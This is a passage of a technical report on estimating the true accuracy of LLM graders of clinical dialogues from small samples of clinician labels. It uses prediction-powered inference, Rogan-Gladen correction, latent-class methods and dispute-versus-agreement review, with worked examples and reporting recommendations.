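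Some evaluations need a convention. The REVISE trial has to divide a continuum of bleeding into two categories, and its results are easier to interpret if every case is divided the same way. But the convention has to suit the place where people will use it. In one JHealthBench-L case, a user with chest pain needs an ambulance. The physicians who wrote the original criterion required the chatbot to give a Brazilian emergency number, which was right for Brazil, but none of 54 replies to the Japanese version of the conversation met that criterion. When the criterion was changed to the Japanese number, 48 met it.

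Who sets the convention also matters. A medical school can decide how strict its examination should be, and its decision makes the labels right for that examination. Researchers conducting a study and labelling models have no such authority. But if the school writes its standard down, a model may be able to apply it as consistently as a clinician would, and the remaining disagreements will be easier to recognise as errors.

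Evaluators can check whether labels record facts or one panel's standard by having two separate panels adjudicate the same sample and record the reason for each decision. If the panels agree and cite the same lines of text, evaluators can reasonably treat the labels as facts. If each panel is internally consistent but the two disagree, they are applying different standards, and a grader's accuracy is interpretable only if the evaluator states which standard it was measured against.

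## Estimating true accuracy from a small sample of clinician labels

Evaluators who can't get clinicians to label a whole test set can often get them to label a hundred items. At the pace of the VeriFact clinicians, 100 labels would take about 12 hours of combined clinician time. If the items are a random sample, that is enough to estimate how often the silver labels are wrong and how often the grader makes the same mistakes, both of which most studies of silver labels leave unknown.

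### Correcting observed accuracy

Suppose a test set has 1,100 items with silver labels. Clinicians adjudicate 100 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the silver labels. On the other 1,000 items, the grader matches 90% of the silver labels. On the clinicians' 100, it matches the silver labels 91 times and the clinicians' labels 84 times. The silver labels overstate the grader's accuracy by seven points on this sample, so the estimate of its true accuracy is 90 − 7, or 83%.

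This method is prediction-powered inference. In general,

estimated true accuracy = A_large + (G_small − A_small),

where A is accuracy against silver labels, G is accuracy against clinicians' labels, and the subscripts refer to the large and small sets of items. The estimate is right on average however bad the silver labels are, because any error they cause in the first term also appears in the last, where it is subtracted.

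The seven points are a net figure. If clinicians overturned 15 of the 100 labels, the grader must have repeated the mistake on 11 and avoided it on four, a difference of seven. The sample therefore suggests that 85% of the silver labels are right and that the grader repeats about 73% of the wrong ones. With these values, the earlier formula for the gap between observed and true accuracy gives 0.15 × (2 × 0.73 − 1), which is again about 0.07.

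The number of overturned labels also determines the precision of the estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a variance that in this setting becomes

A(1 − A)/N + (d − b²)/n,

where N and n are the sizes of the large and small sets, d is the share of labels that clinicians overturned, and b is the net difference. With 15 labels overturned, the margin of error is 7.7 points. But the clinicians' 100 labels alone give an estimate of 84% with a margin of 7.2 points, so adding 1,000 silver-labelled items has made the estimate slightly less precise. The silver labels would have been much more useful if clinicians had overturned only three of them.

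| Labels overturned | Clinicians' 100 labels alone | With silver labels | With silver labels, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 84% ± 7.2 | 83% ± 7.7 | 83.6% ± 6.8 |
| 3 (all shared errors) | 88% ± 6.4 | 87% ± 3.8 | 87.1% ± 3.7 |

The last column uses a version that Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed to avoid the loss in the first row. It starts from the clinicians' labels and adds only part of the information from the silver ones:

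estimated true accuracy = G_small + λ(A_large − A_small).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the silver labels. The best value depends on how closely the two scores correlate across items. It is about 0.4 in the first row and 0.9 in the second.

With large samples, the resulting intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data" (Angelopoulos and colleagues). In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens with small samples, where the same few labels are used both to estimate accuracy and to set λ. For normally distributed scores, tuning λ helps only if the correlation between the clinician and silver scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 clinician labels and 0.24 for 20. Using the same labels for both purposes also tends to make the interval too narrow. The usual remedy is to set λ on one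 half of the sample, apply it to the other half, swap the halves and average the results, but this raises the threshold for 20 labels to 0.35, just above the correlation of 0.34 in the first row of the table. The thresholds for right-or-wrong scores differ somewhat, but an evaluator with 20 clinician labels and silver labels of that quality would probably do as well using only the clinician labels.

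As in the French study, these margins are too narrow when several criteria come from the same dialogue. A sample of 100 criteria from 50 dialogues is therefore more informative than 100 from six, although clinicians take longer to read 50 dialogues.

All of these methods also treat the clinicians' labels as the truth. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that this makes prediction-powered inference vulnerable when a criterion has more than one reasonable answer. The correction then moves the estimate towards whichever answer the clinicians chose when the form allowed only one. If clinicians saw the silver labels first, anchoring leads them to overturn too few, and the correction comes out too small.

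### The most that silver labels can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved an upper limit on how much expert time these methods can save. Give each item two scores, one for whether the grader is truly right and one for whether it matches the silver label, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Even with unlimited silver-labelled items, each expert label can do the work of at most

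1/(1 − ρ²)

labels. In the example with 15 overturned labels, ρ² is 0.12, so the clinicians' 100 labels could never be worth more than about 113. With three overturned, ρ² is 0.73 and the limit is about 364. The tuned method reaches this limit if λ is set perfectly, and no other unbiased method can beat it under the same conditions. Those conditions are that the scores are simply right or wrong, that the experts' items are a uniform random sample, and that the method uses only the scores and not the content of the items.

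Their main theorem shows that, for a pass/fail criterion, ρ² can't exceed one half if the silver labels are right at least half the time but no more often than the grader. Such labels can at best halve the number of expert labels needed, because a mismatch between the grader and a silver label is poor evidence that the grader was wrong. For example, if the grader is right on 95% of items, the labels are right on 90%, and their errors are independent, about two-thirds of the mismatches are mistakes in the labels.

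This is common because evaluators often test a new grader against labels from an older model. The limit is higher if the labels are more accurate than the grader, and it rises from two to four when the labels have half as many errors as the grader's verdicts. Careful review of the silver labels can therefore save clinician time later, as long as it removes errors.

In practice the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues had models supply the answers for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and calculated the largest possible saving for each pair of models. It stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of the time evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting a model give probabilities instead of definite answers helped a little. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how accurate the labels are relative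 to the grader, so better models don't remove the limit if the graders improve too.

High agreement between silver and expert labels doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will need fewer clinician labels. Suppose a grader is truly right on 90% of items and matches the silver labels on 90%, but is no more likely to match on the items it gets right. The silver labels are then right on 82% of items, and the grader's accuracy against them equals its true accuracy. But the evaluator can't know that without a sample of clinician labels, and once they have the sample, the silver labels don't make the estimate more precise.

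For a small test set, the simplest option may be to have clinicians label all of it. The perturbed French dialogues contain 179 criteria, which would take about 22 hours to label at VeriFact's pace. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, so the confidentiality of real examinations wouldn't restrict who could read them.

### Correcting a pass rate

A medical school may want to know what share of its students meet a criterion, and care about the grader's accuracy only because it affects that figure. The grader's verdicts then play the part of the silver labels. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the grader passes a share p of the students, the corrected pass rate is

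(p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1),

where Se and Sp are its sensitivity and specificity against clinicians' labels.

For example, suppose clinicians judge 200 randomly chosen performances and pass 150. The grader passes 141 of those 150, a sensitivity of 94%, and fails 35 of the other 50, a specificity of 70%. It then passes 80% of another 1,000 performances. Corrected for the grader's errors, the pass rate for those 1,000 is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.94 + 0.70 − 1), or 78%.

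| Method | Estimated pass rate (%) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' 200 labels alone | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 78.1 | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 77.0 | 5.4 |
| Tuned version | 76.2 | 4.8 |

Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen when clinicians label a random sample of the same pool. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise because dividing by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.64 here, magnifies every error in the numerator.

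The advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that clinicians can label items from a group whose pass rate differs from that of the test data. A school might calibrate the grader on last year's students and use it on this year's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulated test data with a true pass rate of 50% and calibration data with true pass rates between 25% and 75%. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two rates differed.

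That result assumes the grader's sensitivity and specificity don't change. If this year's failures are subtler and the grader catches only 60% of them, the correct answer in the example above is 74%, four points below the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the error from such a change grows as Se + Sp − 1 shrinks. Sensitivity and specificity may also differ between graders, so each grader needs its own calibration, though the same clinician labels can be used for all of them.

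The Rogan-Gladen correction isn't always more precise than a direct estimate from the same human labels, even with unlimited model-judged items. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the conditions under which it is. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to be more precise at even one pass rate. At 90%, it is more precise when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. For a true pass rate of 90%, which is realistic for an easy criterion, both would have to be about 93%. None of seven model judges met the conditions on a benchmark of chatbot preferences, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

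### Methods that use no clinician labels

Some statistical methods estimate error rates without a set of known correct answers. Dawid and Skene published the best known of these in 1979, for doctors who assess the same patients. It first treats the majority answer as correct and estimates each doctor's error rates against it. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the doctors who seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

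This can work because independent raters rarely make the same mistake, so their accuracy can be estimated from how often they agree. Suppose that three models err independently, and equally often on positives and negatives. Reversing the earlier formula for independent errors shows that if each pair agrees on 82% of the items, all three models must be 90% accurate. If errors are more common on one kind of item than on the other, the method needs the share of items with each pattern of pass and fail. Three raters produce eight patterns, and their shares must add up to one, so seven of the shares are independent. That is exactly enough to solve for the seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.

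The formula can overestimate accuracy when models share errors. Suppose three models are each 80% accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.5, a little below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among leading models. Each pair then agrees on 84% of items, and the formula gives an accuracy of 91%. This 11-point error would be undetectable from the data, because with only three raters the statistical model fits perfectly whether or not its assumption of independent errors is true.

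Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough to estimate prevalence, sensitivity and specificity if researchers use both tests in two populations. Each population gives a two-by-two table with three independent proportions, so there are six proportions for estimating six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. The prevalences must differ, or the second table adds no information about the tests' accuracy. The two tests must also err independently, and each must have the same error rates in both populations.

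This method is probably a poor fit for the French study, even though the study has two tests (a grader and the silver labels) and two populations (the unperturbed and perturbed dialogues, with failure rates of about 11% and 40%). The perturbed dialogues contain many half-completed criteria, which are harder to judge, so the error rates probably differ between the sets. The graders, especially GPT-4o, may also share some of the labels' errors. With these problems, the method would produce estimates of sensitivity and specificity that look precise but are wrong.

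Adding terms for shared errors gives the model more unknowns than labels from two or three raters can determine. More raters help, but some expert labels are still needed because the model can fit well even when its assumptions about those errors are wrong.

Jain and colleagues show how a few labelled sets can anchor such a model. Their 14 judges each wrote feedback and judged the feedback from all 14, which gave 196 acceptance rates. From these, the team estimated 42 unknowns: the share of valid feedback from each writer, and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge. Human labels for five of the writers kept the judges' shared leniency from being counted as accuracy. The largest error in a writer's estimated share of valid feedback was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. However, annotating the feedback from these five models took about 200 hours. The method also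 assumes that each judge is equally lenient towards every writer, which the evidence on favouritism gives some reason to doubt.

### Reviewing disputes and agreements

Sending clinicians only the items on which the grader and the silver label disagree is a poor way to measure the grader's accuracy, though it repairs labels efficiently when clinician time is limited.

Suppose the grader matches 900 of 1,000 silver labels. Clinicians review the 100 disagreements and side with the grader on 50. Correcting those 50 labels raises the grader's observed accuracy from 90% to 95%. The review could not have lowered the score below 90%, because every disagreement already counted as a grader error.

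The 95% figure is correct only if the labels are right on all 900 items where they agree. If both labels are wrong on 5% of those items, the grader has another 45 errors and its true accuracy is 90.5%, close to its original score. Chen and colleagues' methods require that the choice of items for expert labelling not depend on either label, but reviewing only disputes makes that choice depend entirely on whether the labels agree. Reviewing more disputes wouldn't help, because agreements would still have no chance of being reviewed.

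The repaired labels also favour the grader whose disputes the clinicians reviewed. Where that grader agreed with a wrong silver label, nobody has checked the label, so a second grader who was right would still be marked wrong.

The solution is to review some disputes and some agreements, and to record the sampling rate for each. Suppose clinicians judge all 100 disputes and a random 100 of the 900 agreements. They side with the grader on 50 disputes and overturn five agreements. Each reviewed agreement represents nine agreements, so there are an estimated 45 shared errors, and the estimated true accuracy is (50 + 9 × 95)/1,000, or 90.5%.

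The table compares three ways to use 200 clinician labels on this test set. The margins are for accuracy on these 1,000 items and exclude uncertainty about how the grader would do on new ones.

| Items that clinicians review | Wrong silver labels found | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | about 19 | 3.6 |
| All 100 disputes and 100 agreements | about 55 | 3.6 |
| 40 disputes and 160 agreements | about 28 | 3.0 |

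Reviewing all the disputes and 100 agreements finds almost three times as many wrong labels as reviewing a simple random sample, and the estimate is no less precise. An evaluator who mainly wants an accurate estimate should review more agreements and fewer disputes, because agreements make up 90% of the test set and even a small error rate among them has a large effect on the total.

Even if clinicians overturn none of the 100 sampled agreements, about 3% of all agreements, or 27 items, could still be shared errors.

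The same clinician labels can be used to evaluate a second grader if the evaluator keeps the original weights. An item that was an agreement for the first grader still represents nine items, even if it is a dispute for the second. Evaluators can also set different review rates, such as a higher rate for criteria on clinical adequacy than for criteria on whether the student asked a question. Every item needs some chance of review, and the evaluator needs to know that chance. Clinicians should not know which items are disputes, since that would tell them that one of two systems had probably made a mistake.

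### What a study needs to report

Readers can make these corrections themselves if a study publishes the right counts. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) covers much of the background, with five cards containing 45 questions for studies that use language models as judges. The questions cover how the team chose and validated its criteria, which model version and prompt it used, when it accessed the model, whether it tested the judge for validity and reliability, and whether it reports unaggregated results. The answers would reveal many of the problems described so far, including changes in strictness and averages that hide a weak criterion. But none of the questions specifically covers how many reference labels came from a model or how the team selected items for expert review.

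*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends reporting a corrected estimate with an interval that reflects uncertainty from both the test items and the human-labelled sample. In its simulations, intervals based only on the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. STARD, the established guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, asks for a table of the test's results against the reference standard and now has a version for AI.

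Stating where the labels came from is useful in itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of judges for AI coding agents, reports that human experts scored 15 of its 54 code-quality cases and that a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. It warns that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. A reader could look for the results on the 15 human-scored cases, but an accuracy of 90% on so few would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

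The most useful addition for a grader of clinical text would be a table of all three verdicts on the items that clinicians judged. The table below shows a possible breakdown of the 100 items from the first example, in which clinicians overturned 15 labels.

| Grader and silver label | Clinicians: met | Clinicians: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Both "met" | 68 | 9 |
| Grader "met", silver "not met" | 1 | 1 |
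| Grader "not met", silver "met" | 4 | 3 |
| Both "not met" | 2 | 12 |

The study would also have to report the grader's verdicts against the silver labels for the whole test set, its sampling rate for each kind of item, and the number of items from each dialogue or patient. Readers need to know whether the clinicians saw the silver labels or one another's answers, and how the panel settled disagreements. The study should also report how many silver labels the authors' own review changed in each direction.

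These counts also give sensitivity and specificity. Against the silver labels, the grader in the table has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 88%, since it fails 14 of the 16 items with failing silver labels. Against the clinicians' labels, its sensitivity is still 92%, but its specificity is 60%, since it fails only 15 of the 25 items that the clinicians failed. Nine of the ten failures that the grader missed had passing silver labels. With only 25 failures in the sample, the 60% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. A school that relies on the grader to catch failures would need clinicians to judge considerably more than 100 items.
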